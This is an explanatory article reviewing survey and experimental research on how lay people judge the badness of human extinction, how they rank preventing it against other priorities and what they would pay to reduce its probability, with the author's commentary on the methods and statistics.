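# How lay people value reducing the probability of human extinction or global catastrophe

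## What it means to put a value on avoiding catastrophe

A global catastrophe is a disaster that reaches the whole world, such as a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or a large asteroid impact. Human extinction is the extreme case. Psychologists and economists study how the public regards such events and what people would give up to make them less likely. Psychologists have mostly asked how bad people think extinction would be and how much preventing it matters to them compared with other concerns. Economists apply methods they developed to value goods without a market price, such as clean water or wildlife. The answers matter for policy because governments would have to carry out most protective measures and taxpayers would have to fund them.

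People can "care about" extinction in three different senses. Badness is how bad they judge extinction would be if it happened. Priority is how far they think preventing it should come ahead of schools, hospitals and other claims on society's money. The value of a risk reduction is how much a particular fall in the probability of extinction is worth to someone. Economists express this value as willingness to pay, the most a person would give up, usually in money, to obtain a benefit.

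How bad people think extinction would be doesn't determine whether they would pay to make it less likely. A teacher who thinks extinction would be the worst thing that could ever happen may well vote against a tax of $100 a year for a programme that would lower the chance of extinction this century from 2% to 1.9%. She may think a tenth of a percentage point is too little for the money, doubt that the programme would work, or need the $100 for rent. Her neighbour, who cares little about the end of the species, might vote for the same tax because he is frightened for his children.

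### How researchers measure each one

The easiest thing to ask people is how bad an outcome would be. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked Americans to rate human extinction from 1 ("definitely not bad") to 7 ("definitely bad"). This scale separates people who mind a little from people who mind a lot, and it allows comparisons between groups that answered the same question. But respondents give up nothing by choosing a 7, so the same person can give a 7 to extinction, child poverty and the closure of the local hospital.

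People can agree that an issue is a top priority without weighing it against others. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 185 Americans whether reducing extinction risk should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general", and 62.7% agreed. When the same researchers asked another American sample to rank eight issues by importance, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The samples were small and the surveys nearly two years apart, which may account for some of the gap. Coleman and colleagues give a more likely explanation, which is that the agreement question presented extinction in isolation.

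A ranking makes respondents weigh the items against each other, so it is a better measure of priority. However, it gives only their order. Extinction in sixth place could be slightly or far behind fifth, and its place depends on which other items the researcher listed. A ranking also doesn't show whether a respondent would pay for any of the items. *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies* (Johnston, Boyle and colleagues, 2016) gives this weakness as one reason for not using rankings to estimate money values.

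Forced choices can capture some of the differences in badness that ratings miss. Schubert and colleagues described a world with no catastrophe, one in which a catastrophe kills 80% of people, and one in which it kills everybody. Participants who ranked these in the expected order then chose which difference in badness was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dead or the one between 80% and 100% dead. Two people who would both rate extinction a 7 can answer this question differently. However, their answers don't show how much greater the chosen difference is, and the question doesn't involve probability, since each catastrophe is assumed to happen.

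A survey question can measure the value of a risk reduction only if it includes both a payment and a change in probability. Researchers ask such questions in stated-preference surveys, in which people say what they would pay or choose in a described situation. The most common kind is contingent valuation, where respondents value one change as a whole. In a choice experiment, respondents pick between options that differ on several features. A guide from the marine research project MARBEFES (2026) illustrates the difference by contrasting valuing a beach as a whole with valuing it as a bundle of attributes. A choice experiment on disasters might vary the size of the risk reduction, the number of likely survivors and the yearly tax, and the analyst could then work out how much people value each feature separately.

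The methods have a contested history. The first known contingent valuation dates from 1963. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, consultants for Exxon argued that such surveys could not reliably measure what people would pay for things they never use. NOAA, the US agency responsible for the oceans, responded with an expert panel and a set of guidelines. Johnston and colleagues, who updated that guidance, accept that the methods remain controversial but point out that no other method is available for many public goods, because no one buys or sells them.

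An open payment question ("What is the most you would pay?") gets an amount from every respondent, but many people answer zero or name an unrealistically large sum. The alternative is a yes/no question, typically framed as a vote, such as "Would you support this programme if it cost your household $50 a year?" Each answer shows only whether the person's limit is above or below $50, so researchers randomly vary the price across respondents and measure how support falls as the price rises. If 70% vote yes at $20, 50% at $60 and 20% at $200, the median willingness to pay is about $60.

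For public goods, Johnston and colleagues prefer yes/no questions, which ask whether respondents would vote for a programme at a stated price. Respondents who believe that the vote may count and that everyone would have to pay gain nothing by voting against their real preference. However, some respondents take the price as a hint about what the programme is worth, and their votes may respond too little to differences in price.

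All these values rest on hypothetical payments. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* pooled 462 observations from 87 valuation studies and estimated that people say they would pay about twice what they actually pay. Economists disagree about how widely that figure applies. Most of the comparisons behind such estimates involve private goods in experiments, often with questions that gave people little reason to answer truthfully, and some comparisons between surveys and actual votes find no such gap. For extinction, there are no real payments to check the survey answers against. A comparison between two versions of the same survey therefore deserves more trust than a single sum like "$80 a year", because if people overstate by the same factor in both versions, the ratio between the two sums is unaffected.

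Respondents may also value something other than what the researcher described. Someone who is told the risk is 1% but believes it is 20% may answer as if it were 20%. Good surveys include follow-up questions to catch this.

The remaining method is budget allocation. The researcher gives people a fixed sum, real or imaginary, to divide between several uses, so that spending more on one disaster leaves less for another. The shares are good evidence of relative priority, but they don't show whether people would have given that much of their own money, because the researcher chose the total. In a related question, Coleman and colleagues asked what percentage of global income *should* go to reducing extinction risk. Respondents set the total themselves, but most of the money was other people's.

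### Baseline risk and the size of a cut

A question about paying to reduce a risk makes sense only if the respondent knows the probability before and after the reduction. The baseline risk is the probability of the disaster before any measure is taken. The risk reduction is how much the measure lowers that probability, in percentage points unless stated otherwise. Respondents also need to know what period the probability covers. A risk of 1% per century is roughly 0.01% per year, so a respondent who mistakes one period for the other is off by a factor of about a hundred.

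People can describe a reduction in risk in relative or absolute terms, and reductions that are equal in relative terms differ in absolute terms when their baselines differ. Cutting one risk from 10% to 5% and another from 1% to 0.5% halves both, but the first falls by 5 percentage points and the second by only half a point. If 1,000 planets faced each danger, the first measure would save 50 of them on average and the second 5. A campaigner could truthfully advertise either measure as "halving the risk", and a respondent who heard only that phrase would have no reason to pay more for one than for the other.

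Scope insensitivity means that people's valuations change little, or not at all, when the size of the benefit changes a lot. For example, someone might pay $40 to reduce the probability of catastrophe by half a percentage point and only $42 to reduce it by 5 points.

Zero-risk bias is a preference for eliminating one risk over making a larger reduction that leaves some risk. A person shows it by choosing to cut the probability of one danger from 1% to zero when the same money could cut the probability of an equally deadly one from 10% to 5%.

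### Expected value as a benchmark

Calling either pattern a mistake requires a standard for what people ought to pay. The usual standard is expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The essay *Tiny probabilities of great value* compares a charity that saves one life for certain with a charity that has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The second charity saves ten lives in expectation, so it is the better choice by this standard, although it will probably save nobody. By the same calculation, if a danger would kill all 8 billion people alive, reducing its probability by half a percentage point is worth 40 million lives in expectation, and reducing it by 5 points is worth 400 million, not counting the generations that would never be born.

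The benchmark implies that the value of a cut grows in proportion to its size, whatever the baseline. People who accept it may still not pay in proportion, because their budgets are limited. A household that would pay its only spare $50 for one cut cannot pay ten times as much for a cut ten times as large. A weak requirement is that, from a baseline of 10%, getting down to 5% should be worth at least as much as getting down to 9.5%, which seems hard to reject. A stronger requirement is that the larger cut should be worth about ten times as much. Johnston and colleagues likewise warn that tests of whether payments rise *enough* with the size of a benefit rest on assumptions beyond the basic axioms of choice.

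For extreme outcomes, the standard itself is disputed. Coleman and colleagues use expected value only as a benchmark and do not claim that lay people reason this way. They also mention alternatives, including a precautionary principle for catastrophes and theories that allow for risk aversion. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows why the dispute is hard to settle. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for ten years with a probability of 0.999, then for 100 years at a probability 0.1% lower, and so on. Each swap looks excellent because it multiplies the prize by ten for a tiny extra risk. But after 50,000 swaps, the chance of getting the unimaginably long life on offer is less than one in 10<sup>21</sup>, so the person almost certainly dies that night.

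Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value risky prospects has at least one of three unappealing features. It may be "reckless", giving up any sure thing, however good, for a minuscule chance of something good enough. It may be "timid", sometimes refusing an arbitrarily larger prize to avoid a tiny added risk. Or it may deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Expected value is reckless if there is no upper limit to how valuable an outcome can be, and many people who argue for preventing extinction at almost any cost assume that the value of humanity's future has no such limit. A member of the public who declines to pay a lot for a one-in-a-billion reduction in risk may be timid in this sense, and philosophers have not shown that to be irrational. The paradox does much less to justify paying the same for a reduction of half a percentage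 point as for one of 5 points.

### Why private spending is a poor guide

Actual spending is a misleading substitute for surveys when the danger is one that everyone shares. Making an asteroid impact less likely protects everyone, and nobody can exclude the people who didn't pay. Economists call such a benefit a public good, and they call enjoying it while leaving others to pay free riding.

In *Preventing Armageddon*, a 2015 report for American public radio, Goldstein described a foundation that needed about $500 million for a space telescope to find dangerous asteroids and had raised about $10 million. He asked the economist Alex Tabarrok why everyone couldn't just chip in a dollar. Tabarrok replied that each person can reason that if everyone else pays, the planet is protected anyway, so "I may as well keep my buck".

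A shortfall like that is weak evidence of how much people value the protection. Suppose a billion people each valued the telescope at $5. Together they would value it at $5 billion, ten times its cost. But one person's $5 would cover only a hundred-millionth of that cost and make almost no difference to whether the telescope is built. Each person therefore does better to keep the money, and if everyone does, the telescope isn't built. Governments are also tempted to let one another pay. At a congressional hearing in 2013, Representative Dana Rohrabacher asked what the United States had done to get other countries to contribute to asteroid defense.

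Survey designers can avoid this problem by describing a compulsory payment. Johnston and colleagues therefore advise against voluntary donations and favour payments that bind everyone, such as a tax. A respondent voting on a tax cannot keep her money while others pay, so her vote can depend on whether the protection is worth the price to her. Where only donations are possible, organisers can reduce the problem, though not eliminate it, by setting a target and returning all the money if the total falls short.

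People pay to lower their own risk of death, for instance when they buy a safer car, and free riding does not distort those purchases. Economists use such choices to estimate the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people will pay for a small cut in their own risk of death divided by the size of that cut. But these choices concern the buyer's own safety, and people may value the survival of strangers, or of the species, quite differently.

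## Whether people judge extinction as uniquely bad

Many arguments for spending heavily on reducing extinction risk depend on the claim that a disaster that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed almost everyone, because survivors could rebuild. The best-known version comes from the philosopher Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*. He compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. Few people would dispute that this order runs from best to worst. Parfit asked whether the difference between the first two outcomes is greater than the difference between the last two. He wrote that most people believe the first difference is greater, but he thought the second was "very much greater".

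Parfit reasoned from how much time may lie ahead. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization began only a few thousand years ago. If all of humanity's possible history were a single day, only a fraction of a second would have passed so far. A war that killed 99% of people would be a horror, but if the survivors recovered, nearly all of that history would still follow. Parfit expected two groups with very different values to agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by total happiness, would count the lost happiness of everyone who never got to live. Others, who care little about total happiness but a great deal about science, art and progress towards a just world, would expect the highest achievements in these to come in future centuries.

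A person judges extinction to be uniquely bad if she thinks going from near-extinction to extinction is worse than going from no catastrophe to near-extinction. Parfit predicted that most people would judge the step to near-extinction to be worse, but he offered no evidence. Philosophers often cited his prediction, but Schubert and colleagues noted that nobody had tested it before they did.

### Testing Parfit's prediction

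The researchers first checked whether people mind extinction at all. Of 183 Americans, 78% called it bad, and the average rating on the seven-point scale was 5.61. (When Coleman and colleagues later added "neither good nor bad" as an option, the share who called it bad was between 66% and 70%.)

Schubert and colleagues then put a version of Parfit's question to 1,251 people in Britain, recruited through the online platform Prolific. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe", because "peace" has pleasant associations, and replaced the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe. They also lowered the death toll in the middle outcome from 99% to 80%, to make humanity's recovery more plausible.

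The lower death toll matters a good deal. Someone who thinks the 1% who survive a nuclear war would die out anyway will see little difference between 99% and 100% dead, however much she values the future. If 80% die, about 1.6 billion of today's 8 billion people remain.

In the control group, 213 of 257 people gave the expected ranking, with no catastrophe best and 100% dead worst, and so went on to compare the two differences. Only 50 of the 213 (23%) found extinction uniquely bad, so Parfit guessed correctly that most people would not.

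The other British participants each saw one of four variants designed to find out why. In the animals condition, the catastrophe struck the world's zebras instead of people. In the sterilization condition, nobody died, but 80% or 100% of people became unable to have children. The researchers suspected that people focus on the victims, and near-extinction has almost as many victims as extinction. Both variants should weaken that focus, since most people feel less for a zebra than for a human and are less upset by infertility than by death.

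The salience condition kept the original outcomes and added a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, namely that humanity could recover and have a long future if some people survived, but would have no future if everyone died. A careful participant could have inferred this without the reminder. The utopia condition gave participants new information. If there was no catastrophe, or if humanity recovered from the one that killed 80% of people, it would live for a very long time in a world without war, crime or depression. Extinction would mean the permanent loss of all human knowledge and culture.

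Schubert and colleagues repeated all five conditions with 855 Americans. They ran the control and utopia conditions with 196 Oxford students and with 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. Existential risks threaten to end humanity or cripple its potential for good. The table shows what share of each group found extinction uniquely bad, counting only people who gave the expected ranking.

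| Condition | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% (50 of 213) | 19% (27 of 144) | 37% (24 of 65) | 86% (24 of 28) |
| Animals | 44% (98 of 221) | 35% (55 of 159) | – | – |
| Sterilization | 47% (97 of 208) | 29% (44 of 153) | – | – |
| Salience | 50% (97 of 193) | 39% (58 of 147) | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% (165 of 215) | 67% (105 of 157) | 77% (63 of 82) | 95% (35 of 37) |

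Among lay people, every variant raised the share above the control group's, and all but one of the increases were statistically significant. The exception was sterilization in the United States, where the share rose from 19% to 29% with a p-value of 0.059, just above the conventional cut-off of 0.05. The published p-value matches a test with a correction that makes it more cautious, and without the correction the same counts give about 0.04. Sterilization therefore seems to have had a smaller effect on Americans than on Britons (10 percentage points against 23), rather than no effect.

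Two of the chi-squared values reported for the British sample don't match the paper's counts. The paper reports 8.82 for the animals condition, where the counts give about 20, and 30.30 for the utopia condition, where they give about 119. Both errors understate the effects, so they don't weaken the findings.

### Attention to victims and neglect of the future

Schubert and colleagues explain the control results by suggesting that people focus on immediate death and suffering because they feel strongly for the victims, and that they fail to consider the long-term consequences. The researchers add that people's beliefs about the quality of the future also matter. Each variant supports part of this account, though none isolates a single cause.

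The zebra result fits the idea that people are thinking of individual victims, but people may also think about animals differently. Conservation campaigns have taught the public to care about the survival of a species, and few people picture zebras as individuals with lives to lose. The higher share for zebras could come from stronger attachment to the species as well as weaker sympathy for each animal. That share was still below half in both countries.

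Sterilization is the better test because it still concerns humans but involves no killing. In that version, 53% of the British group and 71% of the American group still judged the step to near-extinction worse than the final step to extinction, so horror at mass death can explain only part of the control result. Mass infertility has victims too, since billions of people would lose the chance to have children they wanted. If nobody could have children, the last generation would also grow old with no younger people to look after them, and some participants may have judged the final step worse for that reason.

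The reminder in the salience condition roughly doubled the share in both countries, which is good evidence that many people hadn't been thinking about the long term. It doesn't show that they would reach the same view after weighing everything, because the reminder drew attention to only one side of the comparison. When an audience member at an effective altruism conference asked about a matching variant that would draw attention to suffering, Schubert replied that the team had not considered one (*Psychology of Existential Risk and Long-Termism*, 2018). Some participants may also have taken the reminder as a hint about the answer the researchers wanted. Even with the reminder, half of the British group and 61% of the American group judged the step to near-extinction worse.

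The utopia condition had the largest effect and is the hardest to interpret, because it changed several things at once. It made recovery certain, made the future very long, made it better than the present "in every conceivable way", and stressed the loss of knowledge and culture. Schubert called it "a very strong manipulation" and thought a weaker one might not have persuaded as many people. The gap between the salience and utopia conditions shows that what people expect of the future matters to them, but the experiment can't separate the effect of promising a good future from the effect of promising recovery.

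If people's judgments of extinction depend on how good they expect the future to be, those expectations should help explain the control results. The 183 Americans in the first study expected the future to be roughly as good as the present, with an average answer of 4.48 on a scale where 4 meant "about as good" and 7 "much better". Participants who expected a better future also rated extinction as worse (a correlation of 0.51). In his talk, Schubert mentioned an earlier study in which people expected the future to be slightly worse than the present. Most people, then, don't imagine that extinction would destroy anything like a utopia. Schubert found the correlation encouraging because he thought it easier to inform people about human progress than to change a deep moral conviction.

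But some of the disagreement may be moral. The utilitarian version of Parfit's argument assumes that the world gets better when another happy person comes into existence. When asked whether it does, the Americans gave an average rating of 4.45, barely on the "better" side of the midpoint. People who are unsure about this premise have much less reason to count the lives that extinction would prevent as a loss. That may be why a quarter of the British participants and a third of the American ones did not judge extinction uniquely bad even when survival would lead to utopia. The correlation between accepting the premise and rating extinction as bad was modest, at 0.22.

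### Which answer is the considered one

Among people devoted to reducing existential risk, 24 of 28 in the control condition found extinction uniquely bad, and the utopia description made no significant difference. Schubert and colleagues treat this as a check on their task, because answers to an abstract question went along with a real commitment. They also suggest that the judgment may be a key motive for taking up the cause. The group was small, and the researchers recruited it through the Effective Altruism Newsletter and social media groups on existential risk, where many members had probably already come across Parfit's argument or similar ones. The study doesn't show whether they joined the cause because they judged extinction uniquely bad or came to that judgment after joining.

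Schubert and colleagues found one hint that reflection leads people towards Parfit's view. People who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures the tendency to resist the first answer that comes to mind, were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. The odds ratio was 1.2 in the American sample. The paper reports 1.6 for the British sample, but the coefficient it gives, 0.15, corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.16, so the true figure may be as small as the American one. Such a weak correlation can't show that deliberation changes anyone's mind, since people who do well on the test differ from others in many ways.

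The researchers conclude that lay judgments on this question are fairly unstable and that the unprompted answers may not be people's considered views. That seems right, since the facts in the reminder were true and relevant, and people who overlook a relevant fact are not giving their best judgment. But a prompted answer isn't necessarily a considered one either, particularly when the prompt mentions only the future. The unprompted answer is probably the better guide to how people react when a news report or ballot measure describes a catastrophe without saying what would follow. The prompted answer may be closer to what they would think after a long public debate, although a debate would also remind them of the poor and the sick who need help now.

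### What the question leaves unmeasured

Only people who gave the expected ranking went on to the second question, which excluded 44 of the 257 people in the British control group. Schubert told his audience not to read much into such cases, since online surveys always attract some puzzling responses. That explanation works less well for the Oxford students, 34 of whom (a third of their control group) gave some other ranking. Some of them may have meant it, since a student who thinks the survivors of a catastrophe would lead miserable lives could well rank extinction as better than near-extinction.

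If people who gave an unexpected ranking are counted as not finding extinction uniquely bad, the share who do find it uniquely bad falls from 23% to 19% in the British control group, from 77% to 67% in the British utopia group, and from 37% to 24% in the Oxford control group. The pattern across conditions remains, but the Oxford comparison is affected most. Only 15% of Oxford students in the utopia group gave an unexpected ranking, against 34% in the control group, so the students who reached the second question may have differed between groups in more than the text they had read.

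A more serious limit is that a yes-or-no comparison of the differences can hide a strong concern for the future. Suppose a person assigns one unit of badness to the death of each 1% of humanity, and *L* units to the loss of humanity's future. If he is sure that humanity would recover from losing 80% of its people, those deaths add 80 units, and going from there to extinction adds 20 + *L*. He finds extinction uniquely bad only if *L* is more than 60. Somebody who thought the lost future as bad as the deaths of half of humanity, or 4 billion people, would have been in the majority who did not find extinction uniquely bad.

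Doubts about recovery complicate things further. Let *r* be the probability that humanity recovers after 80% of people die. Near-extinction now carries a probability of 1 − *r* of losing the future as well, so the step to it costs 80 + (1 − *r*)*L*, and the final step costs 20 + *rL*. The final step is the worse of the two only if

(2*r* − 1)*L* > 60.

If *r* is 0.8, *L* has to exceed 100, so the lost future must be worse than the deaths of everyone alive. If *r* is 0.5 or less, no value of *L* is large enough. A person who valued the long future above almost everything, but thought humanity had only even odds of recovering, would give the same answer as someone who counted only the dead. In his talk, Schubert mentioned doubts about recovery as one possible reason for the control results. None of the conditions varied that belief separately, and the control text didn't mention recovery, so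 nobody knows how many participants had such doubts.

### A preference for a longer human history

In Parfit's comparison, concern for the future competes with concern for billions of victims. *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, an undated poster by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, described a study that removed the victims and asked only how long people want humanity to last. Participants compared a longer history with fewer people alive at a time and a shorter one with more, for example 1 million people for 300,000 years and 1 billion for 300 years. Both contain 300 billion years of human life, and the total number of people and their happiness were held equal. People preferred the longer history.

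Someone who cared only about total happiness would have no reason to prefer either. The result therefore suggests that people value humanity's continuation for its own sake. The researchers planned a follow-up to test whether knowing that humanity will go on gives people a greater sense of personal meaning. The preference also resembles the view of Parfit's second group, who believe that the greatest achievements lie in later centuries and that more centuries would bring more of them.

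The poster's abstract gives neither the number of participants nor the strength of the preference, so it supports only the direction of the effect. People may also prefer the long history for more ordinary reasons. An end in 300 years would affect the descendants of people living now, and a world of 1 million people may sound pleasantly uncrowded. Still, the finding is easy to reconcile with the answers to Parfit's question, because people can want humanity to last and be more troubled by 6.4 billion deaths than by the lost future. When Coleman and colleagues gave Americans a list of reasons why extinction might be bad, the most strongly endorsed included the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations, and the pain of the people dying.

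No other team seems to have published a replication of the three-outcome question, or a rebuttal, since 2019. Schubert and colleagues ran the replications in their paper themselves, including five supplementary studies. One of them, Lucius Caviola, also co-wrote the poster and the 2026 surveys, which leave comparisons with non-extinction catastrophes to future research. The samples are also limited. The British participants came from an online platform, and only 35% were women. Answers to the control question are similar enough across samples to make the direction of the result believable, but an independent study that also asked about the chance of recovery would add a lot.

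### How much the lost future adds to the value of prevention

The answers to Parfit's question limit how bad people can consider extinction relative to near-extinction. If a person judges the step from near-extinction to extinction less bad than the step from no catastrophe to near-extinction, she must also judge extinction less than twice as bad as near-extinction. By the expected-value standard, she should therefore value a cut of one percentage point in the probability of extinction less than twice as much as the same cut in the probability of a catastrophe that kills 80%.

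Deaths alone account for part of that. Extinction would kill 8 billion people, 1.25 times the 6.4 billion killed by the smaller catastrophe. Suppose she would pay $40 a year for the cut in the risk of near-extinction, and that her payments depend only on her concern for the dead and the lost future. The extra deaths would bring her to $50 for the cut in extinction risk, and she would have to pay less than $80 even with her concern for the lost future included. This would apply to 77% of the British control group and 81% of the American one, if their payments followed their judgments of badness.

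The same calculation gives a much larger factor for someone who shares Parfit's view. Schubert and colleagues quote an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which he calls conservative, that humanity's future could hold at least 10<sup>16</sup> lives of normal length. Anyone who gave each of those lives the same weight as a life today would judge extinction more than a million times as bad as the loss of 6.4 billion people. Arguments that preventing extinction should come before almost everything else usually depend on numbers of this kind, but most lay people's unprompted answers imply that extinction is less than twice as bad as that loss.

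If people would pay only a little more to prevent extinction than to prevent near-extinction, the loss of the future adds little to how bad they think extinction is, unless they doubt that humanity would recover from near-extinction. People with that doubt may value the future highly but think that near-extinction would probably destroy it too, so they would pay a great deal to prevent either disaster and only a little more to prevent extinction. A payment survey could separate the two groups by asking respondents how likely they think recovery is and comparing what they would pay to reduce each risk by the same amount.

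## How much priority people give to preventing extinction

Coleman and colleagues have studied in the most detail how people weigh preventing extinction against other priorities, in five surveys and experiments with 2,147 people between July 2022 and March 2024. They recruited American participants through Prolific and Chinese participants through Lucid, both online platforms. In four of the five studies, they asked participants for two percentages: how likely extinction is this century, and how likely it would have to be for preventing it to be society's highest priority. The second percentage is called the required likelihood.

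| Study | Participants | Median estimate of the likelihood | Median required likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a, July 2022 | 185 Americans | 5% | 30% |
| 1b, February 2023 | 143 Chinese | 15% | 40% |
| 2, March 2024 | 251 Americans | 5% | – |
| 3, January 2023, control group | 1,000 Americans across both groups | – | 20% |
| 3, group asked first about a city | | – | 9.5% |
| 4, March 2023, control group | 568 Americans across both groups | 12% | 22% |
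| 4, group trained in expected value | | 5% | 20% |

About two-thirds of the participants in both countries called extinction bad, between 6% and 9% called it good, and the rest chose "neither". In the first American sample, 92.4% said that humanity could take actions that would at least slightly reduce the risk of extinction. But only 66.9% of another sample answered above the midpoint of a seven-point scale when asked whether society could "meaningfully" reduce the risk this century. People thought governments could do the most to reduce it and ordinary citizens the least.

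### A highest priority that ranks sixth

In the July 2022 sample, 62.7% (116 of 185 people) agreed that preventing extinction should be the very highest priority, but the 2024 sample ranked it sixth of eight issues, above only transportation and car crashes. Answers conflicted even within the 2022 sample. For about 132 people, the likelihood of extinction they required for prevention to come first was higher than their own estimate, which implies that they didn't think extinction was likely enough. Since 116 and 132 add up to 63 more than 185, at least about 63 people, a third of the sample, must have given both answers.

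The most likely explanation is still that the statement didn't name any competing priorities. People also tend to agree with statements in surveys, so the same people might well have agreed that healthcare should be the very highest priority. Questions that don't mention cost get majority support elsewhere too. *Majority public support for government action on catastrophic risks* (Kerr, Boyd and Wilson, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of 1,012 New Zealanders, in which 66% wanted their government to make specific plans for dangers such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Only 8–15% opposed the measures in the survey, and about a quarter were neutral or unsure. These results suggest that a government would have public support for making such plans, but they don't show what voters would cut to pay for them.

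The answers about money have the same weakness. The median American thought that the world spends 2% of its income on reducing extinction risk and that it should spend 11%. World income was roughly $100 trillion in 2022, so those shares come to about $2 trillion and $11 trillion a year. Few respondents probably had such sums in mind or had thought about what else the money pays for. Some may also have counted spending on clean energy or defence as protection against extinction. The answers still show that people want the world to spend several times what they believe it spends now.

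The ranking is better evidence, but "sixth" is a misleading description of the typical view because participants disagreed about extinction far more than about any other issue. Its average rank was 5.32, close behind law and order at 5.05, and its standard deviation was 2.73, compared with 1.39 to 2.18 for the other seven issues. If participants had placed extinction at random, the standard deviation would have been about 2.3, so the larger figure means that answers bunched towards the two ends of the list. Some people put extinction at or near the top, and a larger number put it near the bottom.

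In a third kind of question, participants in the two experiments said how they would divide limited resources between preventing extinction and each of five issues (healthcare, education, law and order, transportation and homelessness). The scale ran from −3 for strongly favouring the current issue to +3 for strongly favouring extinction prevention. The January 2023 control group leaned slightly towards extinction prevention, with an average of 0.54, while the March 2023 control group leaned slightly towards the current issues, with an average of −0.68. The January participants had just read about a risk that would certainly kill the whole world's population if it happened, which may have made the danger more vivid. The order of priorities depends on how researchers ask, but extinction prevention was not far ahead in any of these direct comparisons.

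### How likely extinction would have to be

Estimates were lower than the required likelihood for 71.4% of people in the first American sample and 64.3% in the Chinese one. Coleman and colleagues had expected lower estimates in China, reasoning that collectivist societies may worry less about technological risks and tend to be more optimistic about the future. The Chinese median was higher, but the difference was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference in required likelihoods. The Chinese data are weaker because 59 of the 202 people recruited there failed the attention check, compared with 13 of 198 in the American survey.

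Taken literally, a required likelihood of 30% means that a 25% chance of everyone dying this century would not be enough to put prevention first. This may be less reckless than it sounds, because the question concerns the very highest priority, which only one issue can be. Someone could want governments to spend heavily on a 5% risk of extinction and still think that healthcare should come first.

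The question also leaves out how much anyone could lower the risk. Making a 30% risk society's highest priority would be pointless if nothing could reduce it, whereas a 1% risk that governments could remove cheaply would deserve their immediate attention. The required likelihood measures how alarming a danger must be before people put it above everything else. It doesn't measure what they would pay to reduce the risk, which should depend on the size of the reduction.

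### Two attempts to change people's priorities

People might put extinction first if their estimate of its likelihood is higher than their required likelihood. If so, lowering the required likelihood should raise the priority they give to preventing extinction. Coleman and colleagues tested this by adapting unit asking, a fundraising method in which donors say what they would give to help one person before saying what they would give to help a group.

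Half of the 1,000 participants first considered the risk of a disaster that would kill everyone in a city of one million people. They said how likely the disaster would have to be for reducing the risk to be the very highest priority. Then all the participants answered the same question about a risk to the whole world. The researchers expected people who had first answered for a million deaths to require a lower likelihood for 8 billion, and they did. The median required likelihood was 9.5% in this group and 20% in the control group. The share of people whose required likelihood exceeded their own estimate of the likelihood was also lower, at 62.7% compared with 75.1%.

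Yet the two groups gave almost the same answers about dividing resources, with averages of 0.64 and 0.54, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers take this as evidence that people don't primarily base their priorities on the two likelihoods.

That evidence is weaker than it looks. The share of people whose estimate met their required likelihood was only about 12 percentage points higher in the city group. If each of those extra people had moved a full point towards extinction and nobody else had moved, the group's average would have risen by about 0.12. The actual difference was 0.10, and the margin of error, with about 500 people in each group, was nearly 0.2 either way. The experiment rules out a large shift in the average, but people who crossed their own threshold may still have changed their priorities.

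In the other experiment, half the participants completed 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value. They learned to estimate the probability of an event and the size of its consequences, and multiply the two. In one example, preparing for an unlikely volcanic eruption was worth the cost because the eruption could kill thousands of people. Participants seem to have learned the method, since 85.4% got at least two of three practice problems right. The researchers then told them to apply it to the remaining questions.

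The training made no detectable difference to participants' priorities or to how likely they thought extinction would have to be for preventing it to come first (a median of 20% with training and 22% without). But trained participants thought extinction was less likely, with a median estimate of 5% against 12% in the control group. As a result, a larger share of them thought it wasn't likely enough for preventing it to come first (77.0% against 60.9%), the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

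They suggest three possible reasons why the training didn't raise priorities. Participants may not have known how to transfer the method from volcanoes to extinction, they may already have been reasoning in roughly that way, or their priorities may be fairly fixed, so that calculations don't change them much. The estimates probably fell for a different reason. After fifteen minutes spent on low-probability events, people may give a smaller number when asked about extinction.

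### Whether people set the bar too high

Under expected value, the required likelihood should fall in proportion as the number of people in danger rises. Suppose a woman says that a risk to a city of one million should be society's highest priority if its probability is at least 50%. At 50%, the risk would kill 500,000 people in expectation. The world has 8,000 times as many people as the city, so a risk to everyone reaches the same expected toll at a probability 8,000 times lower:

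50% ÷ 8,000 ≈ 0.006%, or one in 16,000.

This calculation counts only deaths, and her figure should be lower still if she also gave weight to the generations who would never be born. The group that had just thought about a city gave a median of 9.5%, about 1,500 times the figure based on deaths alone. A 9.5% chance of losing 8 billion people means 760 million expected deaths. If that were the threshold for the highest priority, a danger that was certain to kill everyone in the city would fall far below it.

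The two answers are inconsistent, but the arithmetic doesn't show which one she should change. The researchers hoped that thinking about the city would lead people to lower their figure for the world, but she could just as sensibly raise her figure for the city. An expected toll of 500,000 over a century is 5,000 deaths a year, compared with roughly 60 million deaths a year worldwide. A danger of that size deserves attention, but few people, on reflection, would put it before everything else.

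The same comparison makes the ranking look less foolish. At the median American estimate of 5%, the expected death toll from extinction is 400 million over the century, or 4 million a year. That is more than three times the number of road deaths, which is consistent with people ranking extinction above car crashes. But it is not overwhelmingly more than the number of deaths that better healthcare and higher incomes could prevent, so someone who counts only the present population can put healthcare first without making an obvious mistake. The case for putting extinction above everything else needs a further premise, either that the loss of future generations matters a great deal or that governments could lower the risk cheaply. In the 2019 experiments, most lay people's unprompted judgments gave the lost future too little weight to support the first premise.

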